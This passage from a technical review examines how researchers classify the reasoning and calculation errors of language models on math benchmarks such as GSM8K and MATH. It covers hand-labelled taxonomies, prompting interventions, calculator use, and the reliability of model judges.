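Zhong and colleagues call semantic misunderstanding the major factor limiting models' reasoning. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which one model extracted the question and relevant facts from each problem and GPT-3.5 then solved it. GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's extractions than with its own, and worse with those of Llama-2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. The quality of the extraction clearly matters, but the experiment does not isolate reading, because GPT-4 may do some of the planning when it decides which facts are relevant.

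The results of removing parts of the method support the claim less well. Without any of the three stages, GPT-3.5 solved 76.5% of GSM8K. The final solving instruction alone raised this to 80.3%, and the full method raised it to 82.3%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without any extraction. Leaving out only the core question lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, or about eight problems, while leaving out only the list of facts lowered it by 1.5 points. Having GPT-3.5 state the question first therefore did little to correct any misunderstanding of what a problem asked.

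Majority voting raised accuracy more than restating the problem did. Voting over ten sampled solutions per problem increased the ordinary step-by-step prompt's accuracy from 78.9% to 86.4%, while DUP reached 82.3% with one solution. Voting removed over a third of the failures without any instruction about reading the problem. Calculation and missing-step errors made up only 22% of the failures that Zhong and colleagues sorted by hand. If that mix holds roughly for the full test, some of the failures that voting removed must have been semantic errors, and those were slips. DUP with voting reached 88.6%, so restating the problem still helped.

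The plan prompt's advantage had nearly disappeared on these newer models. In the same tests, the detailed plan prompt scored 79.3% with GPT-3.5, 0.4 points above the step-by-step prompt. With GPT-4, it scored 0.3 points below the step-by-step prompt. Newer models may already plan without being told to.

### Warning a model about known errors

Another approach is to tell the model which errors to avoid. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a model identify the topics in each new problem. Their program then put as many as five summaries of past errors on those topics in the prompt. For each of a dozen error types, they tested the method on 500 samples that had shown that error.

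Accuracy rose by 14.5 points where the earlier error was a wrong least common multiple, by 6.5 for unit errors and by 5.35 for algebraic miscalculations. It fell from 55.2% to 53.8% where the model had misunderstood what the problem required. That loss of seven problems in 500 may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Unlike a warning about units, a warning about misunderstanding doesn't give the model anything specific to check. DUP at least gives it a restatement to work from.

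Warnings can also lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same examples of right and wrong solutions for every problem, its score on MATH fell from 75.8% to 71.3%. They suspect that irrelevant examples steered the model toward mistakes it would not otherwise have made.

Few researchers count the errors in each class again after adding such warnings. Yoshida and colleagues did not, though their prompt based on fine-grained classes did better than a general request to pay attention. One paper that includes a second count is *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4.1 sort the failures of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and write advice against the ten most common categories. On 90 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and on a set of logic problems, failures fell in all but one of the categories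 they counted again. But they did the second count on the same problems that had supplied the categories. The prompt also contained all the advice at once, so no drop can be traced to one piece of advice.

They also tested whether sorting the failures was useful by having GPT-4.1 write its advice from ten unsorted ones. On the AIME problems, accuracy was 52.4% with no advice, 53.4% with advice from unsorted failures and 53.7% with advice from the categories. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. On the logic problems, sorting the failures first added 2.4 points.

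## Errors on competition problems: Minerva and Llama on MATH

MATH problems give a model many more chances to misuse a theorem or mishandle an equation than GSM8K problems, which need only the four basic operations. Two groups have classified failures on MATH by hand, four years apart. The first studied Minerva, a family of Google models from 2022, and the second studied Llama-3.3-70B, the open model behind the 583 failures mentioned earlier. Mistakes in arithmetic and algebra make up about 35% of the errors in the first study and just over 20% in the second. On GSM8K, only 8% of LaMDA's failures came from calculation errors alone. These percentages are hard to compare because each group chose its failures and defined its classes differently.

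### Problems that only the larger Minerva solved

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a group of Google's PaLM models trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva had no calculator or code interpreter. With majority voting over 256 solutions per problem, the 8-billion-parameter version solved 25.4% of MATH problems and the 62-billion-parameter version solved 43.4%.

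The researchers looked at problems on which the 8B and 62B models disagreed. The 62B model was right and the 8B model wrong on 201 of them, and the reverse was true on 15. They then labelled the 8B model's mistakes on those 201 problems.

| Class | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 | 41% |
| Incorrect calculation | 70 | 35% |
| Misunderstood question | 22 | 11% |
| Incorrect fact | 16 | 8% |
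| Solution too short | 4 | 2% |
| Invented mathematical object | 4 | 2% |
| Other | 3 | 1% |

"Incorrect calculation" covers symbolic as well as numerical work. In the numerical example printed, the 8B model was asked for the value of 8 − 5x + 4x² at x = −2. It substituted correctly but then wrote 8 + 10 − 16 = 4, subtracting the last term instead of adding it. The correct answer is 34. In the other example, the model had to find n from √400 = √81 + √n. It squared each term separately, got 400 = 81 + n, and answered 319 instead of 121. The arithmetic after the faulty equation is correct, so using an external calculator would not have changed the answer.

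Incorrect reasoning means a fault in how the steps connect. In one problem, Jenny makes twice as many free throws at each practice as at the one before, and she makes 48 at the fifth. The 8B model halved 48 once and answered that she made 24 at the first practice, but the correct answer is 3. The solution needs three more halvings, which is too many for the missing-step class that Wei and colleagues used.

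One solution in the class for misunderstood questions would probably count as a missing-step error under the repair criterion. In the problem, John is 31 years younger than his father, their ages add up to 53, and the task is to find the father's age. The model correctly found that John is 11 and stopped there, when adding 31 would have given the father's age, 42. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted this as a misunderstanding because the work could belong to a sound solution to a problem that asks for John's age. They acknowledge that some labels depended on human judgement and that some solutions received more than one label.

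### How the selection changes the shares

With majority voting, the 8B model failed roughly 3,730 of the 5,000 test problems. The 201 problems in the table are about one in twenty of these failures, and two rules determined which failures were eligible.

The first rule was that the 62B model had to have solved the problem. That model failed about 2,830 problems, so the rule excluded at least 1,560 of the smaller model's failures, and probably many more. The excluded problems are likely to be the hardest ones, where a model often has no workable method. Leaving them out should reduce the share of planning errors and increase the share of calculation errors.

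The second rule required each model's most common answer to have at least 15% of the votes. For the 8B model, this means that at least 39 of its 256 solutions ended in the same wrong answer. If the model makes a different arithmetic slip each time, its wrong answers are spread over many values, and few of them will reach 39 votes. But if it consistently squares an equation term by term, it will keep getting 319. The rule therefore favours persistent errors and should lower the share of calculation errors that are slips.

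The second rule seems to have excluded many problems. Given the two accuracies, the 62B model must have solved by voting at least 900 problems that the 8B model did not, but only 201 are in the table. The two rules probably push the calculation share in opposite directions, so 35% could be too high or too low for the 8B model's failures as a whole.

The table is better evidence about what improves with size. Lewkowycz and colleagues conclude that the 62B model kept most of the smaller model's skills and became more reliable at both reasoning and calculation. The counts support this: 201 problems were solved only by the larger model and 15 only by the smaller one. In those 15, the larger model's errors were again mostly in reasoning and calculation. Increasing the size beyond 62 billion parameters corrected more errors of both kinds. Asked for the sum of the first 100 terms of a sequence,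 the 62B model reached 150 × 101 − 400 but answered 15,150, the product before subtracting 400. The 540B model gave the correct sum, 14,750.

### Wrong solutions with the right answer

A study of wrong answers misses faulty solutions that end in the right answer. To estimate how common these false positives are, Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions by the 62B model at each of MATH's five difficulty levels. Among correct answers, the share with faulty or incomplete reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. Weighted by how many problems the model solves at each level, the average is 8%.

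The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 correct answers per level. If so, the 30% represents six solutions, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. An average of 8% lowers the model's single-solution accuracy of 27.6% by only about two points.

The problem is worse when a model gets many attempts and one success is enough. The 62B model produced the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems. The researchers read 25 solutions to problems on which it had succeeded exactly once. Four used a wrong method, two depended on a figure that the model had not understood, and another four contained smaller mistakes. In one, Arnold waters his cactuses every 9 days and feeds them every 60. He did both last Tuesday, and the model had to find the day of the week on which he would next do both. It gave the least common multiple of 9 and 60 as 90 instead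 of 180, subtracted 7 for no clear reason, and still reached the right day, Sunday.

Later researchers have found higher rates. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training look for the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with correct answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. These rates may differ from Minerva's 8% partly because the experts also counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity.

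*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on still harder problems. Of 117 correct answers to competition problems, only 58 had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. The graders marked a solution as unsound if it generalized a pattern from a few cases without proving it, an error that checking only the final answer would miss.

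These faulty solutions matter for error shares because some kinds of error are much more likely than others to leave the answer intact. A wrong product nearly always changes the result, but an unjustified assumption may not, because it may happen to be true. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a solution in which a model assumed three values of an unknown function and got the right answer from them. They also found that Llama-3.1-70B had more false positives than a far smaller model specialized in mathematics, mainly because it skipped essential steps and made logical errors more often. Counts based only on wrong answers therefore probably understate logical errors relative to calculation errors, and do so more as the problems get harder.

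### Llama's failures in 21 classes

Yoshida and colleagues studied failures from the whole MATH test set instead of choosing problems on which two models disagreed. Llama-3.3-70B wrote one solution of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers dropped problems on which it reached the limit before giving an answer. This probably removed some of its longest and least successful attempts, so failures caused by having no good plan may be underrepresented.

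Nearly half of the 583 failures (282) were at level 5. Llama failed 26% of the geometry problems (124 of 479) but only 3% of the algebra problems (41 of 1,187).

The researchers started from broad categories in earlier studies, compared the errors within each category, and grouped similar ones. They did this by hand because earlier work had found language models unreliable at this task. They ended up with 21 classes in five groups.

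| Group | Labels | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 185 | Misread figure or table 69; ignored condition 53; added condition 31; misinterpreted condition 27; misread range, quantity or comparison 5 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 32 | Misremembered theorem or formula 19; confused concepts 13 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Numerical calculation 61; algebraic operation 39; miscounting 31; size or order of numbers 4 |
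| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Inapplicable theorem 77; invalid implication 57; wrong choice among candidate answers 38; unsuitable strategy 18; wrong values put into a formula 14; conditions wrongly processed 12; wrong pattern 9; inappropriate operation such as rounding 5 |
| Other | 52 | Transcription 37; no real error 15 |

Arithmetic and algebra account for 135 of the 634 labels, or 21.3%. Yoshida and colleagues report the share as 23.2% of all reasoning errors, but they divided by the 583 problems instead of the number of labels. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the labellers had assigned more labels per problem.

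They do not report how often two labellers would agree. Agreement is hard to reach even on a simpler task. Zheng and colleagues asked their experts only to find the first wrong step, because they considered labelling error types intractable. The first three experts all picked the same step in 59% of the MATH solutions that ended up marked as wrong. Across all four problem sets, the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts out of five agreed. Small differences between the 21 classes, such as 57 against 53, therefore mean little.

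### The largest classes

The most common error was to use a theorem whose conditions do not hold, or to draw the wrong conclusion from one. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is at least 2. The correct answer is 2.5, at x = 2. A well-known inequality shows that the sum is never below 2 for positive x, but it equals 2 only at x = 1, which the problem rules out. A model that answers 2 has the right inequality but failed to check whether equality is possible.

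Knowledge errors are rare by comparison, with 32 labels. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that models have the knowledge they need but reason badly with it. But the two classes are hard to separate. In one problem that Minerva 8B got wrong, f has degree 3 and g has degree 5, and the model gave the degree of 2f + 4g as 8. Lewkowycz and colleagues classed this as an incorrect fact. However, degrees add when polynomials are multiplied, so the model may have applied the rule for products to a sum. In the Llama scheme, that would be an inapplicable theorem.

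The second-largest class, with 69 labels, exists mainly because of how MATH presents its figures. The models in both studies received the figures as code in Asymptote, a language for drawing diagrams, and had to work out from lists of coordinates what a pupil would see at once. For example, one problem asks for the angle *y* in a diagram. The code draws two perpendicular lines from a corner and an arc the long way round between them, so *y* is 270°. Minerva 62B described a sector and a triangle that are not in the diagram, one with an angle of 270° and the other with an angle of 0°, and added the two angles to reach the right answer.

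An interpreter does not help a model read such code. In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained models to combine written reasoning with programs, and they attributed 21 of 100 sampled failures on MATH to misread diagrams. A model that can see images might avoid many diagram errors, so they are weak evidence of how well Llama reads ordinary sentences. Without the diagram errors, the understanding group falls from 185 labels to 116, equal to about 20% of the problems. The semantic class contained 59% and 78% of the wrong answers in the two GSM8K prompt studies, but it was partly a catch-all, and the Llama scheme has separate classes for many of the errors in it.

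Ignored conditions (53 labels) are closer to misreading in the usual sense. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest number of eggs, at least 200, that leaves one egg over whether they are packed in boxes of 12 or of 13. Llama found that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156 and answered 157, which is below the minimum. The correct answer is 313. Calling this a misreading is a judgement, because the model may have read the minimum correctly and failed to apply it at the end. The label covers both cases.

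The logical errors include 57 invalid implications, in which a conclusion does not follow from the true statement it is drawn from, and 38 cases where Llama derived several candidate answers and chose the wrong one. Solving an equation correctly but keeping a root that the problem excludes would be an error of the second kind. The egg solution arguably would be too, since 157 and 313 are both candidates.

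Transcription errors (37 labels) occurred in about 6% of the problems. In these cases Llama reached the correct conclusion but gave a different final answer, which is an encoding error in Newman's classification.

### What an interpreter could remove

Yoshida and colleagues recommend testing models with calculators and computer algebra systems but did not do so. Their error labels still allow a rough estimate of how much such tools could help. The four classes of error in the arithmetic and algebra group differ in what a model would have to pass to the tool.

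**Numerical calculation (61 labels).** These errors are the easiest to remove, because a model that passes the correct expression to an interpreter gets the correct value. An interpreter would have returned 14,750 for Minerva's 150 × 101 − 400.

**Algebraic operations (39 labels).** A basic calculator helps little with these errors because the mistake is in rearranging the equation, not in the arithmetic. A computer algebra system can solve √400 = √81 + √n and return 121, but only if the model enters the equation in its original form. If the model first squares each term and enters 400 = 81 + n, the system will return 319.

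**Miscounting (31 labels).** A program can list the members of a set and count them. When asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from 1 to 9, with replacement, multiply to 24, Minerva 62B found only the pair (6, 4) and answered 1/81. A program that tries all 81 pairs finds four that work. But code can also introduce counting errors. In Python, range(25, 250) stops at 249, so a program that uses it to list every integer from 25 to 250 will be one short.

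**Size or order of numbers (4 labels).** A program can compare two numbers directly, so an interpreter should remove these as well.

If an interpreter removed all four kinds of error, it could correct at most 135 of the 583 failures, or 23%. The actual number would be lower, because some of those problems also have a label from another group. There are 51 more labels than problems, so at most 51 of the 135 can have such a label. At least 84 problems, or 14%, therefore have only arithmetic or algebraic labels. An interpreter used perfectly would correct between 14% and 23% of the failures, provided that the labels include every fault in each solution.

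The upper limit is lower for a basic calculator. Numerical calculation errors affect 61 problems, about 10% of the total, and as few as 10 of those may have no other label.

An interpreter might also prevent errors outside this group. A program that prints its result makes transcription errors less likely, and one that tests every candidate against the stated conditions would find 313 eggs if the model included the minimum. Gou and colleagues point out that many number theory problems can be solved by brute force, which requires no theorem that the model could misapply. But a model that writes programs will also make programming errors. The range above is an estimate for Llama's existing solutions with the computation corrected, and a model that solved the problems by writing code would produce different solutions.

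### GPT-4 on an Indian entrance exam

An older study did give a model a calculator on problems of similar or greater difficulty. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, collected 515 mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They read GPT-4's solutions to 100 of them and noted the first error in each.

They found 34 conceptual errors, in which GPT-4 failed to recall an idea that the solution required, and 30 computation errors. Another 15 were grounding errors, in which it had the right idea but turned it into the wrong equation or quantity. For instance, to find the unshared electrons in a bromine compound, GPT-4 subtracted ten electrons from bromine's seven and got −3. GPT-4 misread one question, and the remaining 20 solutions were sound. It answered about 27 of the 100 correctly, so around seven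 of the 80 flawed solutions ended in the right answer.

Computation errors account for 30 of the 80 (38%), close to Minerva's 35%, but the count includes only the first error in each solution. A solver usually has to recall the concept and set up the equations before computing, so when a solution contains both a conceptual and a computation error, the conceptual one will usually come first. The number of solutions containing a computation error is therefore probably higher than 30.

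The single misreading is harder to interpret. The researchers asked whether GPT-4 had retrieved the right concepts, turned them into correct equations, and computed correctly. None of these questions concerns reading, so the researchers could easily have counted a misreading that led to a wrong equation as a grounding error. They also excluded every problem with a diagram, about 40% of the exam, and problems of this kind caused Llama's largest class of misunderstandings.

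GPT-4's score fell from 0.303 without the calculator to 0.274 with it. A fall of this size on 515 problems could be chance, but a tool that fixed most of the computation errors should have clearly raised the score. The calculator offered only the four basic operations, to keep the comparison with human candidates fair. Arora and colleagues explain that GPT-4 was already accurate with small numbers and made most of its computation errors in symbolic work. In one case it squared 2 − 4y² and wrote 4 − 8y² instead of 4 − 16y² + 16y⁴. GPT-4 also sometimes called the calculator with invalid inputs, or called functions that did not exist.

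The result fits the split in Llama's arithmetic group, where 39 of the 135 labels are for algebraic operations and 31 are for miscounting. On competition problems, a large share of what researchers count as calculation errors are mistakes that a calculator would not prevent.

### A prompt built from the classes

Yoshida and colleagues used their labels to write a prompt with five questions for the model to consider at each step, including whether it has extracted all the conditions, introduced assumptions the problem does not state, and verified the prerequisites of the theorems it uses. The questions target eight classes in the understanding and logic groups, which together have 309 of the 634 labels. None of the questions concerns arithmetic, figures or copying the answer.

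They compared this prompt with three others on 4,300 MATH problems. The default asks for step-by-step reasoning, another added a general request to pay attention, and the third added two broad questions, one about logic and one about understanding the problem. The table gives the average number of wrong answers over ten runs.

| Model | Default | General request | Two broad questions | Five specific questions |
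|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,110.9 | 1,104.8 | 1,102.0 | 1,078.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 691.7 | 596.2 | 473.8 | 442.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,058.1 | 2,067.7 | 2,067.0 | 2,021.6 |

The specific questions gave the best result for all three models, and the improvements are larger than chance would explain. But they are very small for Llama and Gemma, which gave 32 and 37 fewer wrong answers, a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy. The prompt targeted about half of the errors found in Llama's solutions and reduced its wrong answers by 3%.

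Qwen3-32B made 249 (36%) fewer errors, but most of that gain did not depend on the detailed classes. The general request alone removed 96 errors, and the two broad questions removed 218. The specific questions removed a further 31, which is close to the gain for the other two models. Qwen3-32B's results also varied far more between runs with the default prompt, with a standard deviation of 72 compared with 9 under the specific questions. Some of the default prompt's errors may not have been mathematical. For example, some solutions may have reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

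The scoring is another reason for caution, because an answer in this experiment had to match the reference exactly and no one screened out equivalent answers afterwards. Llama's 583 classified failures are 12% of the test set, but in the prompt experiment it got 26% wrong with the default prompt. Sampling differences may explain some of the gap. Much of it probably comes from correct answers written in another form and from problems dropped from the first analysis because their solutions were too long. A prompt that changed how Llama writes its answers could therefore lower the error count without improving its reasoning.

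The test problems were not entirely new to the researchers either. They had drawn up the classes from failures across all 5,000 problems, including these 4,300, and had chosen the prompt's wording by trying versions on Llama with the other 700. This probably made little difference, because the prompt's questions are general and two models that were not used in the design also improved. Yoshida and colleagues take those gains as a sign that models of this size share the same common errors. But a reminder to check every condition could also help a model whose errors are distributed quite differently from Llama's, and the researchers did not classify the errors that remained.

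## Classification by machine and how far to trust it

Yoshida and colleagues could sort their 583 failures by hand, but nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of wrong solutions, so other researchers have used machines. A language model can pick a class for each error from a fixed list, or it can describe each error freely and a program can group the descriptions afterwards. A program can also redo the arithmetic in a wrong solution and check whether that corrects the answer.

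### Nine fixed classes and 1,800 planted errors

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues compiled nine error types from earlier studies and practical examples. They had GPT-4 insert errors of each type into correct solutions, so that they knew the right label in advance. In one example, Tony goes to a store 4 miles away on Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday. He walks at 2 miles per hour on Sunday and runs at 10 on the other two days, and the task is to find his average travel time. The trips take 120, 24 and 24 minutes, for a total of 168 minutes and an average of 56.

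| Type | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 168 ÷ 3 = 55 |
| Counting | Counts the three days as two: 168 ÷ 2 = 84 |
| Context value | Takes the running speed as 20 miles per hour |
| Hallucination | Adds 20 minutes for traffic that the problem does not mention |
| Unit conversion | Converts 2 hours into 2 × 50 = 100 minutes |
| Operator | 168 + 3 = 171 |
| Formula confusion | In another problem, uses a doorway's perimeter as its area |
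| Missing step | Adds Sunday's 2 hours to the minutes: 2 + 24 + 24 = 50 |
| Contradictory step | Finds 120 minutes for Sunday, then uses 140 |

GPT-4 followed a separate rule for each type of error. To create a calculation error, it changed the result of one step without changing the numbers or operators, then carried the wrong value through the later steps. For each type, Li and colleagues made 100 wrong solutions from GSM8K and 100 from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems at the level of a graduate admissions test.

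Two evaluators compared 180 of these solutions with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 92.5% followed the rule for the intended error type. But the evaluators knew which type GPT-4 was supposed to insert, so someone reading only the wrong solution might not choose the same label. For example, many readers would probably label the missing-step example in the table as a unit conversion error, since the solution adds hours to minutes.

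None of the nine types covers misreadings in general, and Li and colleagues leave errors of semantic comprehension to future work. Because every type has the same number of solutions, the data can't be used to estimate how often models make each error. They are mainly useful for testing judges. Researchers still plant errors to fit fixed classes. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses five classes of student error adapted from programming education, including sloppy slips, knowledge gaps and misconceptions.

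### Too many calculation errors

Li and colleagues gave several models the wrong solutions and definitions of the nine error types, then asked for the type of the first wrong step. GPT-4 identified the planted type in 51.6% of the GSM8K solutions and 48.1% of the MathQA ones, compared with 21.1% and 17.3% for GPT-3.5. Random guessing would be correct about 11% of the time.

The wrong labels mostly went to one class. The table combines GPT-4's labels for the GSM8K solutions across all versions of the prompt, leaving out cases where it gave no label. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

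| Planted type | Labelled correctly | Labelled as calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 96% | 96% |
| Hallucination | 95% | 3% |
| Formula confusion | 87% | 5% |
| Unit conversion | 78% | 13% |
| Context value | 54% | 35% |
| Counting | 39% | 43% |
| Operator | 30% | 57% |
| Contradictory step | 27% | 65% |
| Missing step | 10% | 41% |

GPT-4 labeled 1,943 of these 5,167 solutions (38%) "calculation error", although only 8% of the 5,167 contained a planted calculation error. Four out of five of those labels were therefore wrong.

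Li and colleagues suspect that the models do not really understand what each type means. Most of these errors also produce an equation with an unexpected result, which may contribute to the problem. In the contradictory-step example, the solution adds 140 + 24 + 24 and gets 188. The addition is correct, but a judge comparing the total with the correct 168 could easily mistake this for an addition error. A missing step is even harder to recognize, because the judge has to identify a line that is not in the solution.

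The order of the list also affected the labels. The models recognized hallucinations much less often when that type came last than when the list was reversed. Moving the "missing steps" type to the top did not help.

The same bias appears with errors that a model made by itself. In the study of the DUP prompt, GPT-3.5 counted three times as many calculation errors among the step-by-step failures as Zhong and colleagues did by hand. A model judge that picks from fixed classes probably overstates the share of calculation errors. The size of the overstatement depends on the other errors in the sample, because judges often mistake a wrong operator for a calculation error but seldom mistake a hallucination for one.

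### Classes grouped from free descriptions

Sun and colleagues objected to fixed lists because their categories are broad and vague. Their own data set, MWPES-300K, contains 304,865 errors that models made unprompted. They built it and derived the classes as follows:

1. Fifteen models, from the small ChatGLM3-6B to GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini, each wrote ten solutions to every problem. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, the elementary set SVAMP and the multiple-choice set AQuA.
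2. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers, and a model then removed solutions whose answers were right but written differently.
3. GPT-4o received each problem, the wrong solution and the correct answer. It explained what had gone wrong and summed up the reasons in short phrases, with instructions to give fewer than four.
4. Another model turned each phrase into a list of 3,072 numbers, such that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.
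5. A clustering algorithm called K-means grouped the lists. It assigns each list to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.

Sun and colleagues had to set the number of groups beforehand, and they chose 39 because it gave compact, well-separated groups. Two other algorithms, run with default settings on the same data, produced 26 and 28 groups. The number of groups therefore depends on the method, and 39 is not a count of the ways in which models fail.

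The six largest classes account for about half of all labels. These shares are totals over the 15 models.

| Class | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding of problem requirements | 12.2% |
| Lack of verification for final answer | 10.2% |
| Miscalculation in algebraic manipulation | 8.7% |
| Insufficient consideration of constraints | 7.1% |
| Incorrect application of formulas or concepts | 6.9% |
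| Misinterpreted conditions | 6.5% |

GPT-4o can assign the second-largest class, lack of verification, to almost any wrong answer, because a check might have caught the error whatever the original fault was. Using this class as the main explanation for the pencil solution with 14 × 12 = 148 would hide the miscalculation.

Other classes overlap. Misunderstanding the requirements and misinterpreting what the problem asks are separate classes, as are misinterpreting conditions and setting up an equation wrongly because of misread conditions. Miscalculations in algebraic manipulation, equation solving and simplification each have their own class. Some of the smaller classes, such as wrong least common multiples or misapplied trigonometric functions, mainly identify the topic of the problem. None of the 39 classes is for missing steps, so GPT-4o's descriptions of omitted steps must have ended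 up in other classes.

### How the mix changes with the model

The table follows three OpenAI models, from the weakest to the strongest. It combines the three miscalculation classes.

| Class | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood requirements | 11.9% | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Miscalculations | 19.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Boundary conditions not analyzed | 1.2% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
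| Trigonometric functions misapplied | 1.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Approximate number of labels | 91,000 | 58,000 | 35,000 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that errors shift from basic computation to more sophisticated reasoning as models improve. They describe boundary-condition errors as absent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they counted 1,087 of them for that model. They counted 1,351 for GPT-4o and 2,326 for o1-mini, so these errors increase in number as well as in percentage.

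Part of the shift comes from which problems each model fails. A stronger model solves most of SVAMP and GSM8K, so its remaining failures are mainly on MATH, where Sun and colleagues found more errors and more varied ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, fails on many shopping problems that involve no trigonometry. This difference in problems does not explain why o1-mini has more boundary-condition errors than a model that fails far more often. Weaker solutions may break down before boundary conditions matter. GPT-4o may also describe a nearly correct solution more precisely than a badly confused one.

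Larger models do not consistently have a smaller share of miscalculations. From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-405B, misunderstood requirements fall from 13.6% of labels to 8.6%, while the three miscalculation classes fall only from 12.9% to 11.0%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the miscalculation classes stay at about 13% between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

Small percentages in these data are not very reliable. The labels for all models add up to about 1.4 million, or 4.6 per solution, although the prompt specified fewer than four. Many classes have a count of zero for some models, and the smallest count above zero is 209. With tens of thousands of labels per model, some classes should have counts of five or fifty. Small counts were probably dropped or merged, so a class that seems to disappear in larger models may only have become rare.

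### Agreement with people

Sun and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's explanations by hand, sampling 1,000 solutions for each combination of model and problem set. They judged 85% to 99% of the explanations accurate, with the lowest share for o1-mini's failures on MATH. This check supports the explanations more than the classes, because a correct explanation can still be reduced to a vague phrase or put in an odd group.

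Agreeing with an explanation is also easier than arriving at it independently. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) had annotators write their own descriptions of what was wrong with 297 model outputs from 12 data sets, including 17 GSM8K solutions. GPT-4o's description matched the annotator's in 66% of cases. Another model decided whether the two descriptions matched. In a separate test, strong models agreed with a person's decision on 85–90% of such cases. Most of the outputs were not mathematical, so the figure for GSM8K alone could be quite different.

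A comparison by Sun and colleagues seems to favour free description over fixed classes. GPT-4o was 83.3% accurate with their method, but only 35.7% accurate when it had to choose among the nine types that Li and colleagues defined. It also often gave different labels when it classified the same solution again. But the two prompts also differed in other ways. For free description, GPT-4o received the correct answer and wrote an analysis before naming the reasons. For the fixed types, it received only the problem and the wrong solution, and had to give a label with no explanation. A fair test would have let it analyze the solution against the correct answer in both cases.

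The examples in these prompts are not always right either. One example of a free description uses the expression −3(1 + 4i) + i(−2 − i), where i² = −1. The solution multiplies i by −i and writes i² instead of −i², so it gets −4 − 14i instead of −2 − 14i. The sample analysis places the error in the final step, where the solution combines the terms, but that step is correct. In an example for the fixed types, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and repairs raise its value by 150%. The solution takes the increase of $120,000 as the new value. Adding the original $80,000 would correct this, so Wei and colleagues would have called it a missing step, but the prompt labels it "context value".

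People disagree about error classes too. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring AI agents on reasoning tasks, reports a kappa of 0.47 between two people who applied 17 error codes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average kappa of 0.54 with the same two people, so a strong recent model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. The two people's raw agreement was 87%, but any given code is absent from most solutions, so two people can agree often by leaving it out.

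Classifying errors is difficult partly because the definitions of the classes can leave the choice between them open, and a better judge cannot fix that. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which studies riddles and not mathematics, reports a kappa of 0.80 for agreement between people on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.41 on which of 13 error types it showed.

### Deciding by computation

In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) use a formula to classify wrong answers as either reasoning errors or calculation errors.

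The pencil problem illustrates the rule. With letters in place of its numbers, a school buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils, the teachers keep *c*, and *d* pupils share the rest, so the correct answer is (*ab* − *c*) ÷ *d*. When a model gets the problem wrong, a second model rewrites its solution with these letters, and a program compares the formula with the correct one. The solution that starts with 14 × 12 = 148 becomes (*ab* − *c*) ÷ *d*, which matches, so the error was in the calculation. The solution that forgets to subtract the teachers' pencils becomes *ab* ÷ *d*, which doesn't match, so the error was in the reasoning.

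Yang and colleagues wrote such templates by hand for 250 GSM8K problems. From each template they generated 1,000 versions with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. The data set is called GSM-ALT. The table gives averages for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Numbers in the problem | Calculation errors, share of all solutions | Reasoning errors, share of all solutions | Calculation share of wrong answers |
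|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 9.9% | 25.0% |
| 1 to 99 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 59.0% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 44.8% | 19.2% | 71.6% |

The 25.0% is the least certain of the three shares. It comes from only about 200 wrong answers, nearly half of them from Mistral-7B. It is also calculated from the average error rates, while the other two are averages of the six models' shares. Calculated the same way as the others, it would be 28%. Yang and colleagues reported similar shares of 24.8%, 62.3% and 70.4% in an earlier version with 92 templates.

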